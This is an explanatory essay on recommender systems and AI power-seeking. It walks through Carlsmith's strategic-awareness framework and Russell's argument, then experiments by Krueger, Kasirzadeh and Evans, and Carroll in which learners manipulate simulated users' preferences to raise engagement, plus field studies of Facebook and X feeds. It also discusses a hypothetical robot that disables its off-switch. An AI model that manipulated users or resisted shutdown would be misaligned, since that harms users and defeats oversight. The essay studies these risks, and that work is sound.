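# How far recommender systems show that AI can gain dangerous power without strategic awareness

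## What are recommender systems said to show about AI and power?

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user, usually by predicting what that user will do. Facebook's feed, TikTok's "For You" page, YouTube's suggested videos and Netflix's rows of films all use recommender systems. Amazon ran the first widely known one in the late 1990s to suggest further purchases, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies made recommenders central to their products only in the 2010s, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A recommender's operator is the company that owns, trains and deploys it.

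Writers on the risks of advanced AI are interested in recommender systems because those on the large platforms affect what billions of people see, even though nothing inside them represents power, their operator or their own position in the world. The best-known arguments for fearing advanced AI concern machines that understand what power is good for and set out to get it. If recommenders have become dangerously powerful anyway, that understanding would seem to be unnecessary. Whether this inference holds depends a good deal on how a feed works.

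### How a feed is made

An operator wants advertising revenue, returning users and perhaps some civic good. Engineers can't use those aims directly to choose which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody can trace a single choice of post to next year's revenue. They therefore use engagement, which is user behaviour that they can measure, such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers or users want. The choice of proxy can affect what content spreads. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely a user was to click on them, and lurid thumbnails spread across the site. YouTube then switched to ranking by expected watch time.

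Scoring every post for every user would take far too long, so a recommender system first uses a fast program to pick out a few hundred candidates. On Facebook these have come mainly from friends and followed pages, while YouTube can draw on any video it holds. A slower program, a statistical model trained on past behaviour, then estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each candidate, among other actions. It bases these estimates on how similar users responded to similar posts. Two users count as similar mainly when they have engaged with the same things, and two posts when the same people have engaged with them. Age and location help with new users but soon become unimportant.

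The recommender combines the estimates into one score. For a user *u* and an item *i*,

score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁·*P*₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂·*P*₂(*u*, *i*) + … + *w*ₙ·*P*ₙ(*u*, *i*)

where each *P* is the predicted probability of one kind of interaction and each *w* is a weight that engineers choose. Facebook introduced a formula of this form in 2018 under the name Meaningful Social Interactions, with a further adjustment for how close the user was to the person posting. The program lists the candidates from the highest score to the lowest and then makes some corrections, for instance so that one prolific friend does not fill the screen. The user scrolls, and the taps, pauses and swipes go into the record from which the model learns next. That record grows quickly. By the estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves traces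 on more than half a million videos.

Suppose a friend's holiday photo and an acquaintance's angry political post compete for the top place in a feed. The recommender gives likes, comments and reshares weights of 1, 10 and 30. Facebook weighted a reshare at 30 times a like in 2018, but the other figures are invented. The table shows how many interactions of each kind the model predicts if a post is shown 10,000 times. The points are that number times the weight.

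| Signal | Weight | Photograph: expected | Photograph: points | Political post: expected | Political post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Comment | 10 | 6 | 60 | 6 | 60 |
| Reshare | 30 | 1 | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| Total | | 67 | 150 | 32 | 260 |

The political post ranks first, with 260 points to the photograph's 150, although the photograph would draw about twice as many interactions. Facebook's staff realised in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5. With that weight, the photograph scores 121.5 and the political post 89. The order reverses because a person changed one number, while the predictions stayed the same. This is an example of re-tuning, in which an operator changes a recommender's objective, weights, data or rules.

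Engineers used to decide more of the ranking by hand. Around 2010, Facebook's engineers wrote into its ranking formula, EdgeRank, their own judgements about which types of item people find engaging (photographs more than text, for example) and a rule for how much a user wanted to hear from a given friend. Machine learning now makes most of those judgements, separately for each user. The weights on the signals are among the few controls that engineers still have.

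Recommender systems often predict poorly what any one person will like. On most platforms, users engage with less than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. Across millions of users the systems do much better, both at finding posts with very wide appeal and at matching obscure material to the few people who want it. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argues that their power and danger lie at this aggregate level. He also warns against assuming that the systems are cunning. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but psychological insight goes into the design of the apps, and very little of it into the ranking. His example is advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus, which look malicious but are chosen for their click rate. So few people click on any advertisement that one counts as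 a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and the calculation ignores people who leave the page in disgust.

### What strategic awareness would require

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) examined the argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He restricted it to systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it pursues objectives by making and carrying out plans, guided by a model of the world. A planner has strategic awareness if its models are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects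 of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever is useful to many different agents for many different ends in the environments where they act. Examples include money, computing power and authority. Influence is a looser notion that covers any effect on what people see, do or believe, whoever directs it. A catchy tune, for example, influences what millions of people hum without gaining power in Carlsmith's sense.

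Carlsmith's rough test of strategic awareness is whether a system could use its models to predict what would happen if it had access to more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. A strategically aware planner can predict both about as well as a human can, and it uses the same models to make its plans. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, counts as an agentic planner but fails the test because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too. A language model that wrote good answers to the two questions would pass only if it also used that knowledge to choose its own actions.

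An ordinary recommender has no way to represent or answer the same questions. The model takes in a user, an item and some context, such as the device and what the user has just watched. It outputs probabilities of clicks or comments, or an expected number of minutes watched. It has no input that stands for a data centre or an off-switch, and no output that could describe the consequences of controlling one. The word "shutdown" may appear in a video's title, but there it only helps the model predict who will click.

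Recommenders learn to represent things that nobody put into them, but it seems unlikely that one would pick up a notion of power this way. Matrix factorisation, the method behind the top entries in a contest that Netflix opened in 2006, explains a large table of users and films by finding hidden attributes of both. With enough viewing records, it rediscovers film genres, though it has no names for them. Some Black users of Netflix complained that the service showed them thumbnails with minor Black characters, and the company replied that it did not ask its users for their race. Both could be right, since a model can reconstruct something like race from viewing habits. But a model learns in this way only what helps to predict the behaviour in its records, and facts about the operator's servers or the model's own replacement would help very little.

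It is less clear whether a recommender plans at all. It predicts what will follow from showing each item and picks the items with the best predicted results, and Carlsmith does not require a plan to include more than one action. A ranking model could be read generously as a planner that looks one screen ahead, or more strictly as something closer to a thermostat, which he excludes. The choice makes little difference to the question of strategic awareness, since AlphaGo can plan many moves ahead and this does not make it more strategically aware. In *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) writes that the algorithms that maximise clicks on social media cannot reason about human behaviour and do not know "in any meaningful sense that humans exist".

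### From influence to dangerous power

Russell and others nevertheless treat recommenders as a warning about advanced AI. Written out as premises, the argument about strategic awareness that people build on the example is short:

1. Recommender systems lack strategic awareness.
2. Recommender systems have gained large influence over what people see, do and believe.
3. Influence of that kind is dangerous power.
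4. Therefore an AI system can gain dangerous power without strategic awareness.

The premise about awareness is the easiest to grant, because it follows from how the systems work. The premise about influence combines several claims. Recommenders affect what people see by design, but their effect on what people do and believe is an empirical question. When an interviewer for the World Economic Forum asked Russell himself how AI drives polarisation, he replied that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies keep the data to themselves. Whether influence counts as power is partly a matter of definition, but it is also unclear whose power it would be, since it might be attributed to the operator, the advertiser or the ranking model.

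Russell argues informally that the algorithms that select content for social media give an "inkling of the fire we're playing with". Designers typically set such an algorithm to maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on what it presents. Russell thinks the algorithms find a better solution than the expected one of presenting items the user already likes, which is to change the user's preferences so that the user becomes more predictable. It is easier to supply a predictable user with things to click on, so that user brings in more revenue. People with extreme political views, he says, tend to be more predictable in what they click, so the algorithm pushes users towards the extremes. In this way it learns to modify its environment, here the user's mind, to maximise its reward. Russell blames this process for a revival of fascism and for the breakdown of the social contract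 on which democracies rest, and he thinks that NATO and the European Union might not survive it. He attributes these effects to "a few lines of code", while allowing that some humans helped.

Russell narrows the claim in an endnote to the passage. He writes that a simple supervised learner, which only fits its predictions to past data, may not have this effect unless engineers combine it with A/B testing, in which they try different versions on different groups of users to see which does better. He expects the effect from bandit and reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from the results of their own choices, as long as they work with some representation of the user's state or history.

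Elsewhere Russell has explicitly described this influence as power. The New Statesman quotes him as saying that these algorithms, though not particularly intelligent, have "more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history". This is a strong claim about reach, but it does not settle whether an algorithm holds power in Carlsmith's sense, because that kind of power must be useful for many different goals and a ranking model has only one.

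In the book the example serves a different thesis, about objectives. Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for the Alignment Newsletter, connects the recommender passage with what Russell calls the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and forgot about his food and his daughter. Similarly, a machine that efficiently pursues a badly chosen objective produces results that nobody wants. The example supports that thesis if the recommender pursues a poor proxy and has a very large audience, and it hardly matters whether the recommender has power of its own. Russell's argument about machines that protect themselves concerns another sort of system. A sufficiently intelligent robot told to fetch the coffee will understand that it cannot do so if it is switched off, which gives it a reason to disable the switch. It may have similar reasons to acquire money.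 Present-day recommenders are not like that. According to Computing's *Social media*, an article on the future of these systems, Russell said in his BBC Reith Lectures that such simple algorithms "cannot even protect themselves", and added that corporations do this for them.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whose 2020 analysis Carlsmith considers the most similar to his own, listed three ways in which AIs might come to hold too much power over humans. They might pursue power as a means to other goals, pursue it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming for it, for example because humans gave it to them. The recommender example fits the third possibility, which Ngo largely left out of his analysis of the intentional behaviour of advanced AI. He did note that a system selected for doing well at something need not have that thing as its own goal. An agent could therefore be very good at playing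 the stock market, and accumulate power by doing so, without understanding how its success affects society. Ngo calls this "competence without comprehension", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

If recommenders belong anywhere on Ngo's list, they belong among the systems that gain power without aiming towards it. That category includes systems that are simply given power. An operator that lets a ranking model fill the front page of its app gives the model some power, much as a railway gives an automatic signal control of a junction. If the model's choices made users steadily more dependent on the app, the model would gain further power through its own operation. This is blind power accumulation, in which a system's power increases through optimisation or selection although the system does not represent power as useful. The claim that recommenders have gained dangerous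 power is far more interesting if it means accumulation than if it means a handover.

### Three claims that rest on the example

People use recommender systems to support conclusions of quite different strength, and it is easy to move from one to another without noticing. One is the existence claim that at least one kind of AI system has acquired dangerous power without strategic awareness. A single genuine case would establish this claim. A critic could argue that recommenders have little influence, or that the power belongs to someone else. Even if the case stands, it doesn't show how often AI systems gain dangerous power this way or how much power they can gain.

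Russell is mainly interested in the scaling claim, that a more capable optimiser would do more harm. "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do", he writes at the end of his passage on social media. Later in the book he argues that there are two ways to change how a person behaves. One is to leave the person's aims alone and alter the circumstances, by offering money or pointing a gun, which is expensive and difficult for a computer. The other is to alter the person's expectations and aims, which is much easier for a machine that is in contact with people for hours every day and controls their access to information. He thinks a machine that understood human psychology could gradually guide people towards whatever satisfied its objective. If it had orders to reduce energy use, it might persuade them to have fewer children. This claim is hard to assess because an optimiser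 that understood people so well might well understand its own situation too, and so have strategic awareness as Carlsmith defines it. Recommenders would then be precursors to a system that is dangerous in a different way, and a poor guide to how that system would behave.

The scope claim is that researchers studying AI risk should not limit their analysis to strategically aware systems. It opposes restrictions like Carlsmith's, which he adopted deliberately. Carlsmith accepts that one could discuss AI systems that cause catastrophes without mentioning agency or objectives. But one would then have to explain why anybody should expect such catastrophes, and he finds the case strongest when it relies on something like agentic planning. He also thinks that harm from systems that do not seek power is easier to contain. A defender of the scope claim can answer that recommenders provide the explanation,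 since they optimise hard for a crude proxy and serve an enormous audience. The scope claim could survive even if the existence claim failed, because a system might do great harm while holding no power of its own.

Recommenders differ from the advanced AI in the risk arguments in three ways that complicate these claims. A recommender does not resist when its operator retrains it or switches it off, and operators routinely re-tune their recommenders, as Facebook did when it cut the weight on reshares. Both differences bear on whether a system can keep power when people try to take it away. A recommender also does not turn the attention it captures into resources under its own control, since the advertising money goes to the operator. This bears on whether the system had gained any power in the first place.

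## Can a system that knows nothing of power learn to change its users?

Russell argued only informally that an algorithm that optimizes for clicks will change its users. Other researchers have built small simulations in which a learning system can improve its score by changing its users, and have tested which training methods lead it to do so.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general phenomenon. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's inputs caused by its own outputs. A news recommender's inputs are its users and their interests, and its outputs are the articles it shows them. If engineers score the recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks, better predictions will raise the score. The score will also rise if the users become easier to predict, either because the unpredictable ones leave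 or because those who stay develop simpler tastes.

Some shifts of this kind are welcome. A good collision alarm makes its own predictions false, because drivers brake when they hear it. The news recommender is a problem because its designers wanted better predictions about their existing users, but the accuracy score can improve just as much if they get different users instead.

A system may never learn a behaviour that would benefit it, so Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would show the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. For example, if some users are hard to predict, an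 incentive to drive them away is present. The incentive is hidden if the training method ignores which users return the next day. A different method might reveal it, but the recommender might still not pursue it, because it is too hard to learn which articles drive those users away.

Whether an incentive is hidden thus depends on the training method as well as the objective. Even if engineers keep the same objective, changing the training method can change how the system treats its users.

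### A bad guess that pays off later

Krueger and colleagues built a test of this that is small enough to work through by hand. At every step, a learner predicts two random numbers, both averaging zero. The first, here called the steady target, always has a variance of 1. The second, the switchable target, normally has a variance of σ², but its variance falls to zero at any step that follows a prediction above 0.5 for the steady target. The loss is squared error, and the intended solution is to predict 0 for both.

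For a target with mean zero and variance *v*, a constant prediction *c* has an expected squared error of *v* + *c*². Predicting 0.5 instead of 0 for the steady target therefore adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the error. At the next step, it removes the switchable target's entire variance, σ², from the error, so it lowers the total over the two steps whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. In the table, σ² is 1 and each error is the sum for both targets.

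| Prediction for the steady target | Error at step 1 | Error at step 2 | Total over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Just above 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 13.5 |

Gradient descent, the standard way to train such a learner, adjusts each prediction to lower the current error. For the steady target, that error always falls as the prediction moves towards 0. The previous step has already fixed the switchable target's variance, so current predictions for the steady target don't affect the current error on the switchable one. The gradient therefore doesn't include the later reduction in error, and the learner settles at 0.

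Population-based training adds an outer loop, a second process that compares versions of a learning system and keeps the better performers. The method trains many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed interval it scores them, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. In the test, a learner whose prediction has strayed above 0.5 has an average error of about 1.25 at the end of the interval, against 2 for the others, so the outer loop tends to copy it even though no learner has looked ahead.

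Learners almost never acted on the incentive when trained with gradient descent alone, but they often did with population-based training, especially when the population was large and the interval between outer-loop steps was short. A large population is more likely to contain an odd learner that does unusually well, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

An outer loop isn't strictly necessary. In a second test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, where defecting earns half a point more immediately but loses a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it ought to defect. Population-based training again produced learners that cooperated. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, also produced cooperation in 10 of 30 runs, with no outer loop.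 Such a learner mostly repeats its last move, so the rewards it records for cooperating come mainly from steps that follow cooperation, where rewards are higher. Cooperating can then look about as good as defecting. These Q-learning failures needed a contrived start, with one artificial memory of a defection that went badly. Even so, a system restricted to immediate reward had learned a behaviour whose benefit came later.

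Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. If a learner accepts a worse score now to improve its surroundings, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, and the first falls behind its rivals. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The worst exception was a population of ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

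### A toy news site

The same paper describes a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has a loyalty, which determines how often it visits, and a set of interests, which determine what it clicks on. At each step one user arrives, a small neural network picks the type of article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. The user's loyalty then changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that article's topic always goes up slightly. Krueger and colleagues based these rules on two known effects: people drift towards outlets that suit them, and people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before.

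The researchers trained the network to predict which article the user would click on. In each of 20 trials, they ran two matching populations of 20 learners, one with the outer loop and one without it. The outer loop copied the most accurate learners every ten steps.

The rules of this world make users change whatever the training method. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster than without it, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they had started. Below 60% accuracy, learners trained this way caused less change than the others, but above it they caused more change for the same accuracy. This gives slight support to Russell's view that a more capable optimiser would do more harm, although Krueger and colleagues call their site "an extremely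 crude representation of reality".

Context swapping failed on the news site. Combined with population-based training, it made no significant difference to the speed or extent of the shift, and without population-based training it mainly hindered learning. The copies of the site start with identical audiences, which soon diverge. A learner that moves to another copy then serves users whom other learners have shaped, and the best recommendations for them may be different. A remedy that fails once audiences diverge doesn't look promising for a real platform.

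### User tampering

The learners on the news site were plain predictors that exploited changes in their users only with an outer loop. Some newer recommenders use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise reward over a whole sequence of actions. Later clicks count by design, so the incentive to change users isn't hidden. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, report that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use such systems. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy to increase long-term engagement.

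Kasirzadeh and Evans use a causal influence diagram to analyse whether a recommender can learn to change its users. This is a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which, with separate symbols for decisions and rewards. A naive diagram of a recommender contains only its record of recent clicks, its recommendations and its rewards. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records for the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable for the opinions and interests that the system can't observe. With that variable included, the diagram shows that a recommendation can affect the user's later opinions, which affect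 later clicks and so the reward. A recommender can learn from clicks alone to increase its reward by changing users' opinions.

A system can learn to tamper with its users wherever this path exists, and Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that it exists in practically all the leading designs based on reinforcement learning. They also tried to find out, using a simulation, whether a system will exploit the path.

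In each simulated session, the recommender shows a user 30 posts, each of which is left-wing, centrist or right-wing. It counts how many posts of each kind it has shown and how many of each kind the user has clicked on, and it earns one point per click. The five simulated users differ in their chances of clicking on each kind of post. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans then added a polarisation rule, loosely based on research into social media users. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the other side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side rises by an average of 5.5% of its current value, up to a maximum of 75%.

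Q-learning arrived at much the same policy in every training run. With a left-wing user, it began with left-wing and centrist posts for about a quarter of the session, long enough for the clicks to show which way the user leaned. For roughly the next quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these drew few clicks. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts to a user who was now keener on them. Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist user, whom the polarisation rule doesn't affect, got a mixture that matched their initial tastes. The policy also worked on types of user that had not appeared in training.

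All this gained the recommender very little. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude policy that recommends posts at random for the first third of a session and then sticks to whichever kind has done best, and the two got similar numbers of clicks. A rough calculation from their settings shows why. The recommender's seven right-wing posts raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 40% to about 58%. Its 15 left-wing posts then bring about 8.7 clicks, and the first half of the session adds about 2.7, for a total of about 11.4. The crude policy's ten random posts include three or so right-wing ones, which happen to raise the same chance to about 48%. Its 20 left-wing posts then bring about 9.6 clicks, and the random posts add about 2, for a total of about 11.6.

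Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept converging on tampering when other policies would have done about as well. The small difference also means that an operator in this world could give up tampering with almost no loss in performance.

The simulation's main limit is that it has a built-in rule that exposure changes what users click on, which is the point a sceptic would dispute. The experiment shows only that a learner will use such a rule if it is there. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that little can be inferred from their simulation about how tampering would look in a real system. They also chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas industry mostly uses deep Q-learning, which might settle on a harmless policy that is nearly as good. Real users may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025)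 criticises earlier models for treating people as passively influenced by everything they are shown, and instead models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences.

### Preferences that are easier to satisfy

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, simulates something close to his conjecture about predictable users. The simulated users' preferences can move around a circle. All users start close to the same point. At two other places on the circle, users choose less randomly, and a recommender gets more engagement from users who have moved to one of those places. Preferences change by a rule from economics, in which people partly adopt the tastes they expect the available content to satisfy.

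Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic recommender, which maximises only the next response, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole session. They judged the items users chose by the preferences those users had at the start. A third recommender also used reinforcement learning, but its objective gave equal weight to engagement, to the items' value under users' initial preferences, and to their value under the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations.

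| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning, broader objective | 5.28 | 6.21 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement by driving nearly all users' preferences to one region of the circle. The things these users chose were worth nothing by their original standards. With the broader objective, engagement fell by about 30% and most of the damage disappeared.

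The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less far, without any reward for doing so. Hiding an incentive removes a reason for the behaviour, but the behaviour may still occur as a side effect. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes how this might happen in general: users' behaviour becomes training data, the trained algorithm selects what users see, and what they see affects how they behave next. Lerman calls the resulting misalignment "functional, not intended", but her paper is conceptual and doesn't test the idea.

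Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and that it may not do so in real settings. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

There is still little evidence from real users. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a review of research on how recommenders affect behaviour, points out that experiments on live platforms are short and subject to the platforms' policies, while simulations rest on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. One compromise is to have language models play the users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users received recommendations only for action and horror films, and after about 20 pages they tended to rate those genres more highly. Nobody programmed this change into the simulation, which is an improvement on the simulations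 above. But the language models may simply have reproduced what people have written about familiarity and taste, and the paper calls for more validation.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on real users of a large short-video platform. During a week-long campaign, the platform carried videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking scores of these videos for a randomly selected group of users. That week, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

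Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign drew responses from these users, the responses went into the training data, and the recommender kept showing them more celebrity content. If this is right, the users had liked celebrities all along and only the system's estimate of their tastes had changed. The experiment is good evidence that the feedback loop operates on real platforms and can have lasting effects, but not that a recommender changed what anybody wanted. When someone attributes a rise in engagement to changed preferences, a better estimate of existing tastes is another possible explanation.

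### Company tests as an outer loop

The ranking models on large platforms mostly fit past records, like the plain learners that passed the tests of Krueger and colleagues. A/B testing, which Russell discusses in an endnote, might supply an outer loop. Carvalho (2022) likewise writes in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* that operators select recommenders to improve some metric, either by human choice or through reinforcement learning. But none of the experiments above modelled a company's testing programme, so comparing such a programme to population-based training is an inference.

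After an A/B test, a company releases the better version to everyone and starts the next test from it. In an invented example, version A draws 100 clicks per user every week. Version B draws 97 in its first week, but its users' tastes shift towards what it shows them, and in the second week it draws 106. The company would keep A after a one-week test but B after a two-week test, by 203 clicks to 200, and its engineers might never learn why B won. This can happen without either version factoring in the second week, because the test counts that week's clicks.

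There are reasons to expect a weaker effect in practice than in the toy experiments. Population-based training revealed the incentive most often with many learners and short intervals, but a company may compare only a few versions at a time, over days or weeks. If it randomly assigns users to new groups for each test, the users whom one version has changed will be spread across all the versions in the next test, much like in context swapping. Engineers can also investigate how a version won and decide not to release it.

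The length of the tests also matters. Luo and colleagues warn that standard A/B tests measure direct, short-term responses and miss the slower interaction between users and algorithm. A test too short to detect a change in users can't alert engineers to it or favour a version because of it. Short tests could still select for slow changes by accident, if the material that wins quickly also alters people's tastes over the following year. A/B testing seems most likely to act as an outer loop when tests run for a long time and the company counts return visits. It is unknown whether A/B testing has ever led a company to choose a recommender that changes its users.

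The mechanism works even in very simple systems. The predictor in the supervised test consisted of two numbers. The network on the toy news site took a user type as input and gave probabilities for ten article types, and the Q-learning recommender had six counts and a table of expected clicks. None of them could represent power. They learned to influence their future inputs because their outputs affected those inputs and the training process, or the outer loop around it, rewarded the results.

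## How much influence over people do recommenders have?

In most of the simulations, users changed because researchers had programmed them to. Field experiments on real feeds can show whether real people change too, and by how much. These experiments measure three kinds of influence that are easy to confuse: a recommender's effect on how much time people spend on the feed, on what they see, and on what they believe or want.

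A recommender can have a large effect of one kind without having a large effect of another. A feed of cooking videos might keep someone watching for two hours a day without changing their politics. Russell's claim about social media concerns preferences, so figures on screen time or reach don't establish it. A recommender's influence is also only the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Many people would still open Facebook every day if it listed posts by date, so the total time they spend there overstates the ranking's effect. The most useful studies therefore give randomly chosen users a different feed and compare them with users who keep the old one.

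### Time and exposure

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes a large experiment of this type that Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran in cooperation with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the American presidential election, they gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. The others kept the ranked feed. Users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there.

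*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without the platform's help. In 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Beforehand, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the study could test both switching the ranking on and switching it off. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 82% of those moved to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off made no clear difference to how much they used X.

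The effect on exposure was clearer. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting, so the two columns below compare feeds for the same people.

| Share of posts on X | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
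| Conservative in content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal in content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Ranking cut the share of posts from news organisations by more than half. The political tilt was much smaller, at two or three posts in every hundred.

The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in its chronological one, but much of that difference may have come from emergency measures that Meta later withdrew. Meta was altering the ranked feed while the experiment ran. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024), a letter to the journal Science, pointed out that the company had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. The letter also found, in a separate set of Facebook data, that the untrustworthy share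 of news views fell by about 24% from election day.

The measures probably don't account for the whole difference between the feeds. Even if they had cut the untrustworthy share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ranked feed without them would still have contained about 22% less of this material than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and the measures covered only part of the period. The 24% drop also suggests how much an operator can change people's exposure to such sources by re-tuning a feed.

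Averages hide large differences between users. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, discusses a later paper from the same collaboration in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median American Facebook user saw, but 23% of accounts received nearly 80% of all content from these sources. For the most exposed 2.5% of accounts, they supplied around 60% of the political and social content that came from pages and groups. These figures understate exposure because they leave out any source that Meta's fact-checkers hadn't caught at least twice. They also don't separate material the recommender pushed on people from material people sought out.

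### Opinions move less than feeds

Guess and colleagues found no detectable effect of the chronological feed on polarisation or political attitudes. Two companion experiments on Facebook, one removing reshared posts and the other showing users fewer posts from like-minded sources, also had no detectable effect on polarisation. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) put the effect on affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party, below 0.03 standard deviations in all three experiments. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and an effect of 0.03 would move somebody from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. People who saw no reshared posts did know less about the news, by 0.07 standard deviations.

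The break-glass measures may have affected these results too, because a chronological feed has less to improve on when the ranked feed has already been cleaned up. But the average participant answered the polarisation questions about six weeks into the experiment, when the measures had barely begun, so the measures probably distorted the exposure figures more than the attitude figures.

The later Meta paper tested beliefs more directly. For three months around the same election, researchers removed posts by repeat offenders from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 consenting users, which cut those users' exposure to such sources by roughly 70%. The team measured ten outcomes on both Facebook and Instagram, including whether people believed false claims and how well they could tell them from true ones, and none changed. As UTS points out, however, the experiment removed only about three of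 the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The result is good evidence that those three posts made little difference over three months, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the other 247.

On X, opinions did move, though only in one of the two experiments. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome on X | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
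| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative share of accounts followed | +0.17 | +0.01 |

Switching the ranked feed off had no statistically significant effects. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations moves the person in the middle to about the 55th percentile. In this case, 25% of the people who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Seven weeks on the ranked feed didn't change which party people supported.

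### Does the influence outlast the feed?

People who lost the ranked feed stayed where they were politically. If switching the ranking off simply reversed the effect of switching it on, they should have moved about 0.12 standard deviations in the liberal direction. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. The ranked feed shows users posts by conservative activists, some users follow those activists, and a chronological feed then keeps showing their posts.

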